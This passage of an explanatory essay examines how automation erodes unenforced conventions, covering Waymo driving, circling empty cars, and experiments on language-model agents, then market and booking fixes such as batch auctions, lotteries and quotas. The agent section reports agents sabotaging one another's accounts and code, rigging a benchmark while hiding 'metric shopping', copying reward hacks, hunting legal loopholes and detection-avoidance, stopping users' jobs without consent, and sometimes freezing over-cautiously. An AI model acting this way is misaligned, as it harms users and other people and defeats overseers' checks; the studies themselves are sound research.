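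Ludwick said the service couldn't grow in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change, and that a car that is too passive disrupts traffic for everyone. One frequent passenger had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. Ludwick also said that rules can conflict. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line, but they must not block traffic either, so they drive around a stopped delivery van, and Waymos now do too. He didn't mention drivers like Rojas, so the change isn't direct evidence that exploitation had become a serious problem.

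Some of the new behaviour went beyond taking the car's own turn. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo in September 2025 after it made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. At a four-way stop in San Francisco, another pulled away alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian said a third started accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. There were also reports of Waymos rolling through stop signs, although the company says it designs them to stop fully. At the time, California police couldn't ticket a driverless car, but the law was about to change.

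The U-turn broke a written rule, while the car that left the four-way stop early did much what Rojas does. In the game of chicken, other drivers learn from both kinds of behaviour that a Waymo won't always give way. People in the junction experiment almost never went ahead of the car that never yielded, which suggests how strongly they respond to this. An autonomous car can have this effect without being willing to crash, by moving off promptly when its turn comes, before anyone has time to take it.

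Waymo has a better safety record than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* summarises a July 2026 study of four American cities by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body. Per mile, Waymos had 68% fewer crashes of the kind drivers normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymos had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers, though the sample was small.

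The researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, weren't crashes or happened off public roads. They also had to estimate which of the rest a human driver would have reported. Even so, an 81% reduction in injury crashes is too large to explain away easily. Axios doesn't give separate figures for before and after the change, so the reduction doesn't show whether assertive driving made Waymos more or less safe. San Francisco's crowded streets are a simpler explanation for its smaller reduction than assertive driving is. Most discourtesy, such as taking another driver's turn at a stop sign, doesn't cause a crash and so doesn't appear in the figures.

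### Empty cars that keep moving

An autonomous car also removes a human limit that keeps streets clear. Cities have been able to charge for parking without worrying that people would keep driving to avoid the fee, because a driver can't circle the block all day and also be at work. An autonomous car can avoid the fee by circling empty while its owner is in the office.

Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, used data on 86,453 car trips to central San Francisco on a typical weekday in 2015 to estimate what owners of autonomous vehicles would do. Those who paid for parking paid an average of $2.94 an hour. He calculated that an electric car driving at 2 km/h would cost its owner $0.48 an hour. At 14 km/h, the average speed on the main downtown streets in the afternoon rush hour, it would cost $1.98. Owners whose cars have to pass the time would therefore save money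 if the cars drove in slow traffic.

Cars can also create the jam. In a computer simulation, Millard-Ball added cars to the downtown streets one by one and made each car take the slowest street at every junction, unless it might get stuck there. The cars didn't communicate, but they gathered on the same streets. Their speed had fallen below 2 km/h by the time there were 4,000 of them, which is fewer than 15% of the number of cars parked downtown at the busiest hour. He then compared the cost of circling with the cost of the alternatives for each trip.

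| Cheapest choice | Share of trips | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Park as before, already free | 39% | $0 |
| Drive to a free space on the street | 13% | $1.34 |
| Drive home and come back | 8% | $0.65 |
| Circle | 40% | $0.64 |

Whether circling or a free space is cheaper often depends on the length of the visit. From the Ferry Building on the waterfront, a return trip to a typical free space would cost $1.46 however long the car stayed. Circling would be cheaper for about the first three hours. With all these options, the average cost of waiting would fall from $4.66 to $0.48 a trip. Using a standard estimate of how people respond to parking prices, Millard-Ball calculated that car travel to, from and within the centre would more than double.

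He presents these model results as an illustration of the likely scale, not a forecast. The simulation included no buses, pedestrians or ordinary traffic. The calculation kept parking prices fixed, although car parks might cut them to compete, and assumed that people would own their autonomous cars. Shared taxi fleets would reduce the problem but would still have idle cars outside rush hours. Measurements of such empty driving are harder to find. Waymo is the only large robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios, and a total for driverless miles doesn't separate empty cars from those with passengers.

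People have done something similar when it was easy enough. Airports used to rely on drivers not knowing when to arrive for their passengers. Millard-Ball notes that once drivers had mobile phones, they could circle the terminal until their passenger rang, and many airports opened free waiting areas to stop the circling.

Circling is certainly free-riding, since the owner uses scarce road space and leaves others to bear the delay. It is less clear whether circling exploits a convention. Queue-jumping stops working when everyone does it, but circling costs the owner less as more cars join in, because they slow one another down. The advantage disappears only when the streets are so full that the car can't get back to collect its owner. In Millard-Ball's example, 70,000 people leave the Super Bowl and each has a car creeping along the last block to meet them, so nobody can get home. One remedy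 is to charge for using the road.

### When drivers stop taking turns

Automation could also affect how people treat one another, even if they remain at the wheel. Shirado and colleagues tested this with 300 people, who were paired up and drove small robot cars over the internet. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each player earned up to $1.50 a round, depending on how quickly they reached the other end. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

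Some cars had no assistance. Others braked automatically once when they came close to an obstacle, swerved automatically at the last moment, or did both. Both players in a pair had the same assistance. In the main experiment, half of the pairs could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds in which players were taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
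|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Messages helped players take turns when they steered manually, but not when automatic steering was available. With automatic steering, players drove faster, sent fewer messages and usually relied on it to avoid the other car.

The payoffs explain much of this. Let b be the value of an unobstructed run and c the amount by which swerving reduces it. A player who swerves gets b − c, and one who goes straight gets b if the other swerves. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing, so each has a reason to give way sometimes. With automatic steering, players who both go straight get b − c\* instead of crashing, where c\* is the reduction from an automatic swerve. If c\* is no larger than c, going straight is at least as good as swerving, whatever the other player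 does.

Players with automatic steering alone didn't lose money by giving up courtesy. When players could send messages, those with automatic steering alone earned an average of 65 cents a round, while those without assistance earned 56 cents. They also earned more than unassisted pairs who successfully took turns, and had fewer collisions. People had been taking turns to solve a problem that the software now solved better. But players were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, regardless of how much they earned.

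The results for cars with both kinds of assistance are stronger evidence of harm. These cars stopped, slowed down and then swerved, which took longer than swerving by hand. Players would still have earned most by taking turns, but they rarely did, even when they could send messages. Removing the danger of a head-on crash seems to have been enough to stop them cooperating.

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 pairs, compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. People communicated more and took turns more often with the physical cars, but automatic steering outweighed this effect. In both experiments, however, partners always had the same assistance and met repeatedly. On most roads, a driver who lets somebody in will never see them again and has to hope that another stranger will return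 the favour.

The loss of courtesy would be more serious if it lasted after the technology was gone. Shirado and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of players by switching off automatic steering after five rounds and telling them so. The players didn't give way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds, although the danger of a crash had returned. Another 15 pairs began without assistance and changed their behaviour quickly once they got it. The contrast suggests that people lose the habit of taking turns faster than they recover it, but so few pairs and only five rounds of recovery can't show how long the effect would last.

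## Whether language-model agents respect conventions that nobody enforces

Waymo's engineers decided how readily its cars should take their turn at a stop sign, but nobody makes comparable decisions for a language-model agent in each system it might enter. The user gives the agent a goal, and the agent works out how to reach it, including how long to wait, how often to ask and whether to consider anyone else.

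If a language-model agent exploits a convention, the cause may be the user's instructions, the model's training or the design of the system. All three probably played a part when an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, which is why people still argue about who is to blame. Experiments can separate the causes by changing one and keeping the others the same.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

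An agent that breaks a norm may not know the norm, or may know it and still not follow it. *NormAct* (2026) describes a way to tell these apart. An AI planner is given a scene and an ordinary goal, which it can reach by either respecting or violating an unspoken social norm. The planner gets no hint in one version of the test, a general reminder about norms in another, and the specific rule in a third. Only the hint differs, so a planner that violates the norm without a hint but complies after the general reminder must already have known enough to comply.

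Agents seem to break unfamiliar norms mainly because they fail to work out what the norms are. *NormGym* (2026) gives a newcomer a task among agents that already follow a norm, without telling it what the norm is. The tasks were easy for Anthropic's Opus 5, which completed 95.7% of them. When told the norm, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task and followed the norm 90.7% of the time.

But waiting one's turn is a familiar custom. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic found that its models understood, for example, that people who supply information have their own incentives, but lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". Mythos 5's attack on an open-source maintainer fits this pattern, since the model could usually recognise the harm when asked.

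### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A program that makes 30 requests a second makes 108,000 an hour, more than any person would have the patience to make. Making requests this often helps an agent only while others make fewer, and exploiting a convention works the same way. The experiment shows what can happen when a human limit is missing from the start and nothing replaces it. There was no convention to exploit, because none of the participants were holding back.

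The flood also depended on how similar the agents were. Anthropic calls agents "low variance", meaning that copies of a model with similar instructions tend to make the same choices, even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once.

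Suppose a system has 100 users, each with a 5% chance of flooding it with requests on any given day, and it can cope with up to 15 who do. If the users decide independently, an average of five will flood it each day, and more than 15 will do so only about one day in 27,000. If the users are 100 agents that always make the same choice, the average is still five, but on one day in 20 all 100 flood the system and it fails. Someone who tested a single agent would find the same 5% chance in both cases.

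Anthropic expects real agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different instructions and histories and come from different companies. The calculation still applies in part whenever many users rely on the same model. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on good practice, but its success would depend on how readily the models cooperate.

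### Agents with incompatible orders

In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents orders that could not all be carried out. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. None of them started with any information about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and observed each run for four hours.

All the models quickly treated the other agents' interference as deliberate and retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Users had given ordinary orders and had not asked for any of this. An employee who found colleagues undoing the same work would probably have asked a manager what was going on.

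Every model had the same orders and the same server, so the differences in how the conflicts ended must come from the models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or were never settled. Agents that reached a truce had often realised that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

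Mythos 5 was less gentle than the 98% figure suggests. In some runs, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. In several others, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. That is better than sabotage, but nobody had asked those users. The truces were also between copies of one model, which may understand one another more easily than agents from different companies would.

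### Loopholes in written rules

Agents may also keep to a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Schneier (2021) predicted in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that AI would do this to tax codes, financial regulations and other social systems. In an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, he had widened the word "hacking" to include what tax lawyers do when they find a loophole. He argued that societies can cope with human hackers because institutions work at the same speed and scale as the hackers do, but that the US tax agency could not deal with dozens of new loopholes at once, let alone thousands.

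Schneier also thought an AI might cheat without knowing it. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers knowingly programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same trick simply because it worked.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested part of this prediction with 72 simulated systems of rules. They trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in repeated rounds:

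1. The model reads the rules, its role and the way outcomes will be scored, and writes several plans.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions, works out what they would lead to in the simulated world and gives the result a score.
3. Training makes the first model more likely to write plans like those that scored well.
4. If a plan has exploited a loophole, the researchers' program adds a rule to close it, and the next round begins.

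In 32 of the systems, the researchers had taken real regulations and removed amendments that closed known loopholes. 61% of these loopholes reappeared in the model's plans, although nobody had told it to look for them.

The rules on drug patents are an example. American law let the maker of a brand-name drug delay approval of a cheaper copy for 30 months by suing over a patent. The model first found that a company could do this several times for the same copy, which Congress stopped in 2003. It then found that the company could pay its competitor to stay off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. Its later plans used tactics such as moving patients to a slightly altered drug. Bills in Congress would restrict these tactics, but no law does yet.

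In another system, the model had to get a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. Its plan included "hidden city" ticketing, booking a cheaper flight that continues beyond the traveller's real destination and skipping the last leg. It recommended taking only hand luggage, because checked bags would travel on to the final airport. It also recommended keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. Liu and colleagues call the model's strategies technically compliant, but the advice about accounts looks more like avoiding detection.

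Training may have contributed less than the headline result suggests. When the researchers asked the untrained model for a large number of high-scoring plans, it found 54% of the historical loopholes. It may have remembered some of them, since they had been described in news reports and policy documents. Memory is less likely to explain its results on 20 systems that the researchers set in invented worlds, where it found 61% of the planted loopholes and the trained model found 52%. The model evidently had much of its ability to find loopholes before this training, and asking for the highest score was enough to bring it out.

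The model often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but hardly ever when they asked for a high score. When it had to judge the trained model's plans, it recognised only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. Closing loopholes one by one didn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100, the model kept finding new ones, and some later plans used the same trick in language that sounded more compliant.

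The study's main weakness is that a language model stood in for society. Liu and colleagues checked some of the model's work. People accepted about 90% of its translations of plans into actions, and its decisions about which plans matched known loopholes agreed with human judgements in 93 of 100 cases. These checks show that the model interpreted the plans sensibly, but not that the plans would work against a regulator who changes course, a judge who looks at the purpose of a law, or an airline that notices. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage.

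Schneier said an AI hacker would need formal rules, a clear goal and feedback, and the experiment also gave the model all three. He thought the ambiguity of most real systems would protect them for a while, but this study doesn't test that. He also expected defenders to gain in the long run, because they could use AI to find loopholes before a law came into force. Liu and colleagues likewise propose testing new rules this way, with experts checking the results.

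Five years after Schneier's article, Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare agents to genies that grant wishes exactly as worded. They propose measuring a "genie coefficient", which is how far an agent's actions depart from what its user meant. They still think AI can't grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. Anthropic instead thinks the models often have the knowledge but don't act on it. If Anthropic is right, better understanding alone will not make agents hold back.

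### How cheating spreads

People often keep a cooperative norm only while they think enough others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found something similar in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a short program to pass several tests, but one test was faulty, and correct code failed it. An honest agent had to accept the failure or report the problem. An agent could also cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass that test.

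When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could see a shared record of their teammates' code, where the system labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
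|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The agents may have taken the label as permission, or they may have learned from the cheat how to pass. Vaid's results support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission mattered. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and about a third of the agents who saw them still cheated, so catching a cheat doesn't help much if other agents can still learn from it in the record.

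Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, put one persistent cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

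These agents broke a written rule rather than exploiting a convention. The experiments are more relevant to how conventions erode, because the agents' willingness to keep the rule depended heavily on what they saw others do. Even after seeing six teammates all submit honest code and fail, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. However, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

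### When each user has an agent

People who share a budget or a calendar often adjust to one another without a formal rule. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether agents do the same when each serves a different user, by comparing teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for Opus 5 when the agents in the teams could send messages.

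| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, agents shared a food order or a travel booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order often paid before it received the message containing the request.

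The agents sometimes held back too much. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. The agents in Anthropic's job queue, by contrast, had flooded the system. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day because they would not move a routine appointment. This spared the routine patient a change but left the urgent patient without timely care.

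Some models' agents interfered with other users much more than others did. On the computing budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5's agents and none for Opus 5's. A model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because it freed the budget for more important jobs, though the affected users might still object.

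The design of the system accounts for much of the gap, because the same models did better as coordinators. At the clinic, more precise instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, which was better than the coordinator. So the agents could do the work, but they didn't figure out on their own what the clinic needed. The study included no human teams, so it doesn't show that agents are worse than people at sharing. A group of human assistants might also do worse than one good planner.

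### Agents in a group of people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied 24-member groups of people and agents. All members of a group had to describe the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, members in random pairs wrote their descriptions separately, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over time, a group could develop a shared way to describe the shape. The table shows the average similarity of the final descriptions, where 1 would mean identical in meaning.

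| Agents in the group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 of 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 of 24 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 24 | 0.53 |
| 12 of 24 | 0.59 |
| 18 of 24 | 0.73 |

Three agents helped people agree, mostly by adapting to human descriptions. With eight or twelve agents, neither side adapted fully to the other, and agreement fell. With 18, the group agreed again, but people adopted the agents' style of description. Groups led by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those led by agents used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in the agent-led groups said they agreed less with the final description, even though they had adopted it.

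The agents had an advantage because they began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. People were at first less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI, but this reluctance disappeared in the groups with 18 agents. Each agent played the game as intended, without trying to take over, and the outcome resulted from their similarity, as it did in the job queue.

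This is a coordination convention, like driving on the right, so the agents exploited nobody by changing it. The people still lost some say over the language they shared. It is uncertain how many agents it takes to cause this. The groups were small, and all the agents ran on one family of Qwen models. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model for eight of the 24 members, the average similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73, because that model was less consistent and influenced the people less.

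Flint and colleagues found that a committed minority too small to switch a population of agents directly from one word to another could sometimes do so by first switching it to a third word. Someone who wanted to change a convention on purpose might therefore need fewer agents than a direct change would require. But fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word needed less total commitment than the direct change.

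### Teaching agents when to give way

If agents don't pick up norms reliably, developers can try to state them. For *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues had 96 people play a simple crossing game, with one player controlling a pedestrian and the other a car. Each player started with 50 points, lost some by changing speed and gained 50 by crossing first. In a collision, the car's player lost 100 points and the pedestrian's lost 150.

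Yang and colleagues studied 3,456 games between people and identified three features of successful encounters. It became clear early who would go first, one player pressed ahead while the other gave way, and the player with the better position or speed usually went first. The researchers wrote these principles into the instructions for language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small programs to copy the models' decisions, and people played against those programs.

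People paired with the program that followed the principles earned a combined score nearly four times as high as people paired with a basic program without them, and 43% higher than pairs of people. But a program whose instructions put avoiding collisions first came within about 11% of the best combined score, so most of the improvement over the basic program didn't require the principles. In separate tests of the language models, that instruction made them overly cautious, and they went first less often than people did. Waymo's early cars had the same weakness, which let other drivers push in front of them.

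Programs trained on records of human games scored lower than programs given the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worst, apparently because it never learned how to recover from a bad start. The principle about who has the advantage was especially useful when a program played against a copy of itself. Identical programs tended to make the same move unless they had this principle, which let one go while the other waited. An explicit norm can therefore reduce the trouble that near-identical agents cause, at least in a game with two players and a clear advantage, which is simpler than most shared systems.

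### Whether newer models show more restraint

The newest Claude models behaved well in several of these experiments. In Vaid's tests, Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, and Opus 5 never stopped another user's job without consent. Mythos 5 reached a truce far more often than earlier models. Within each comparison, every model had the same instructions and systems, so these results are good evidence that training can make agents more restrained.

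Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make agents respect conventions that nobody enforces. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. Mythos 5, which made peace with its own copies, had attacked an outside project in the AI Security Institute's July test. Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force more quickly, and treats their willingness to cooperate as separate from their other abilities.

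Good conduct in one test also doesn't reliably predict good conduct in another. Vaid cites a study in which Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's own experiments with later models showed the reverse pattern. Some newer models are better at recognising tests, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret. The evidence of improvement is therefore much stronger for particular models in particular settings than for a general trend.

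Even a real improvement would reach shared systems slowly, because people will keep using older and cheaper agents alongside the best ones. In Vaid's networks, one persistent cheater among 256 agents was enough to make cheating spread.

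## Replacing human limits with explicit rules

The owner of an exchange or a booking site can't choose which agents use it, but can change its rules. Where agents have removed the effort that used to hold people back, a new rule can add another deterrent, such as a fee. It can also reduce the gain from an act, so that being slightly faster or trying a hundredth time achieves nothing.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

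Time priority gives the whole prize to the faster firm, however small its lead. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which work as follows:

1. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, without showing them to other traders.
2. At the end of the interval, it finds the single price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer.
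3. Buyers who bid more than this price and sellers who asked for less all trade at it. If there are too many orders at exactly this price, the exchange shares out the trades without regard to who was first within the interval.

Suppose a firm's messages reach an exchange 0.1 milliseconds sooner than a market maker's. In continuous trading, the firm wins every race between the two. If the exchange instead holds a batch auction every 100 milliseconds, the lead matters only when news arrives so late in the interval that the firm's order gets in and the market maker's cancellation does not. This window lasts 0.1 milliseconds, so the lead matters for only 0.1% of news.

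Even then, the firm may gain little. If the market maker is still offering a share at 100 when it is now worth 102, and several rivals get their orders in, they have to outbid one another. The price rises towards 102, and most of the gain goes to the market maker.

A longer interval gives more protection but makes everyone wait longer.

| Time between auctions | Share of news for which a 0.1 ms lead matters | Average wait for an order |
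|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 10% | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.1% | 50 milliseconds |
| 5 seconds | 0.002% | 2.5 seconds |

An auction every 100 milliseconds is still too fast for people. It protects slower machines from faster ones, and ordinary investors benefit if market makers then charge a smaller markup.

The main objection is that no new price can form between auctions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites a model in which traders do best when auctions are far more frequent than news, because news comes at unpredictable times. This is a stronger objection to slow auctions than to fast ones. The average FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute in 2015, while an exchange that held an auction every 100 milliseconds would hold 600 a minute.

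### What happened in Taiwan

The Taiwan Stock Exchange provides the best evidence from a large market, although it made the opposite change. It held an auction every five seconds until 23 March 2020, then moved to continuous trading to improve efficiency and transparency, according to The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024).

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared Taiwan's 100 largest shares with shares in South Korea. After Taiwan switched to continuous trading, traders who had posted offers lost more to those who reacted first. Trading became more expensive in the most heavily traded shares and cost about the same in the least traded of the 100. But *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (Citadel Securities, 2022), which used Hong Kong as the comparison, found narrower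 spreads and more stable prices. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in how exchanges work.

Aldridge also cites a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies. Faster traders got more of the benefit, and individual investors lost more on smaller companies' shares. The studies' results are partly compatible because they cover different shares, but all of the studies had to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic, which disrupted markets in the same weeks. Taiwan's five-second intervals were also 50 times as long as 100 milliseconds, so its experience is weak evidence against the faster version.

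Major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions as of 2024, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Several European venues hold periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but Aldridge notes that the European regulator found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. The auctions depend on the continuous market, so they can't replace it.

The exchanges that would have to change the rule also have a financial reason to keep the races. They earn more when trading volume is higher, and Indriawan and colleagues found that volume rose after Taiwan's switch, probably because of latency arbitrage.

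IEX, an American exchange, uses a speed bump instead, delaying every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second. The delay helps traders who ask the exchange to keep their order in line with the best prices elsewhere, because the exchange can update the order before a faster trader's message arrives. It doesn't protect offers at a fixed price, because delaying everyone equally doesn't change which firm wins a race. An exchange could delay only the traders who accept offers, which would give market makers time to cancel, but investors would then sometimes try to accept an offer they could see on the screen and find it gone.

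### Auctions that don't end on time

The rule for ending an auction can also make speed more or less valuable. eBay auctions ended at a fixed time. Amazon, which also ran auctions around 2000, extended an auction until ten minutes had passed without a new bid. Both sites bid automatically for buyers, up to a maximum each buyer had entered, so in principle nobody had to watch the clock.

On eBay, however, bidders could benefit from waiting, because some people raise their bids only when outbid and have no time to respond to a bid in the last few seconds. Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared the two sites in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002). The last bid came in the final five minutes in 40% of eBay's computer auctions and 59% of its antiques auctions, but in about 3% of Amazon's auctions of either kind.

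The two sites had different buyers and sellers, which could explain part of the gap. But Roth and Ockenfels later ran a laboratory experiment with Dan Ariely in which only the ending rule differed, and people again bid late much more often when the deadline was fixed.

An extendable deadline favors bidders who don't get tired, such as AI agents. In an auction this advantage is limited, because anyone who keeps bidding has to offer more each time. A campsite with a fixed price has no such limit, so a park that wants to stop rewarding speed needs another way to choose between campers.

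### Lotteries for scarce places

A lottery collects requests over a day or a week and draws the winners at random. In the earlier example, 5,000 people, 150 of them with fast agents, wanted 600 restaurant tables. If each person gets one entry in a lottery, everyone has a 12% chance of getting a table, with or without an agent.

The lottery removes the advantage of speed but depends entirely on the limit of one entry per person. If each of the 150 agents enters under 20 names, there are 7,850 entries. An honest entrant's chance then falls from 12% to 7.6%, while each agent's user has about an 80% chance of getting at least one table.

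Lotteries also attract people who would not bother to queue. If entering takes one click and 15,000 people do it, each has a 4% chance, whether they have planned the trip for months or entered on a whim and may not turn up. A queue gives some weight to how much people want a place, though it also favours those with flexible jobs and fast internet.

Organisers can combine a lottery with other criteria. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, draws lots among grant applications that score above a cutoff. Polishing an application that already clears the cutoff doesn't improve its chances, so applicants and assessors both save work. mySociety, a British charity that builds websites for dealing with public bodies, describes this scheme in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* and argues that services should openly state their criteria for rationing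 instead of favouring people with more resources.

Another version requires applicants to contribute some of the resource they use. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for language technology conferences, received about 17,000 papers in May 2026, and 38% came from authors with no available publication record. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), each paper must name a qualified person who will help with reviewing, and one person can support at most two papers. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity, and some will get no review.

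The burden falls mainly on newcomers, who are the least likely to know a qualified reviewer. ACL Rolling Review considered letting each of them submit one paper without offering a reviewer but decided that this wouldn't work, because most authors who offered no reviewer were already submitting only one. The policy took effect in October 2026, too recently for results.

### Fees and refundable deposits

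A fee can limit claims when effort no longer does. In the earlier example, 10,000 households each had a 20% chance of a £200 refund, worth £40 on average. Once agents had cut the cost of filing to £40 at most, every household filed, but the office could handle only 2,500 claims. With a £30 fee, only the 2,500 households whose other costs are below £10 would still file.

The £30 fee solves the office's problem but charges people the same whether their claims are good or bad. A deposit that the office returns if the claim succeeds is better, because people with good claims are more likely to get their money back. The table compares the fee with a deposit of £37.50. A household with a 20% chance of success would pay the same on average under either.

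| Chance of success | Expected refund | Cost of the fee | Average cost of the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £10 | £30 | £35.63 |
| 20% | £40 | £30 | £30 |
| 90% | £180 | £30 | £3.75 |

The deposit deters weak claims slightly more than the fee and costs people with strong claims much less. A similar deposit could deter careless reports of software flaws. A restaurant deposit that diners get back when they arrive would make it expensive to book ten tables and use only one.

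Someone with a strong claim still needs £37.50 to spare for the deposit, which is hard on the people many public services exist to help. An office could exempt people on low incomes, but they would then have to prove their income. Schmitz and colleagues note that charging for welfare applications is illegal in many jurisdictions. The office must also not profit from refusing claims, so somebody independent should decide who gets the deposit back.

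### Quotas and proof of identity

A quota restores the limit on how much one person can do. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. arXiv's explanation, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), says that there used to be a "practical limit" on how many papers a person could produce, and that moderators stepped in only when someone was well above it. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026.

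The volunteer moderators who check submissions had become overloaded. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time. This could delay other researchers' papers by days or weeks.

The quota applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can get around it by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. It also restricts productive researchers whose work is good. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to the time its volunteers can spare. Researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, she argues, and rejected papers also count towards their limit.

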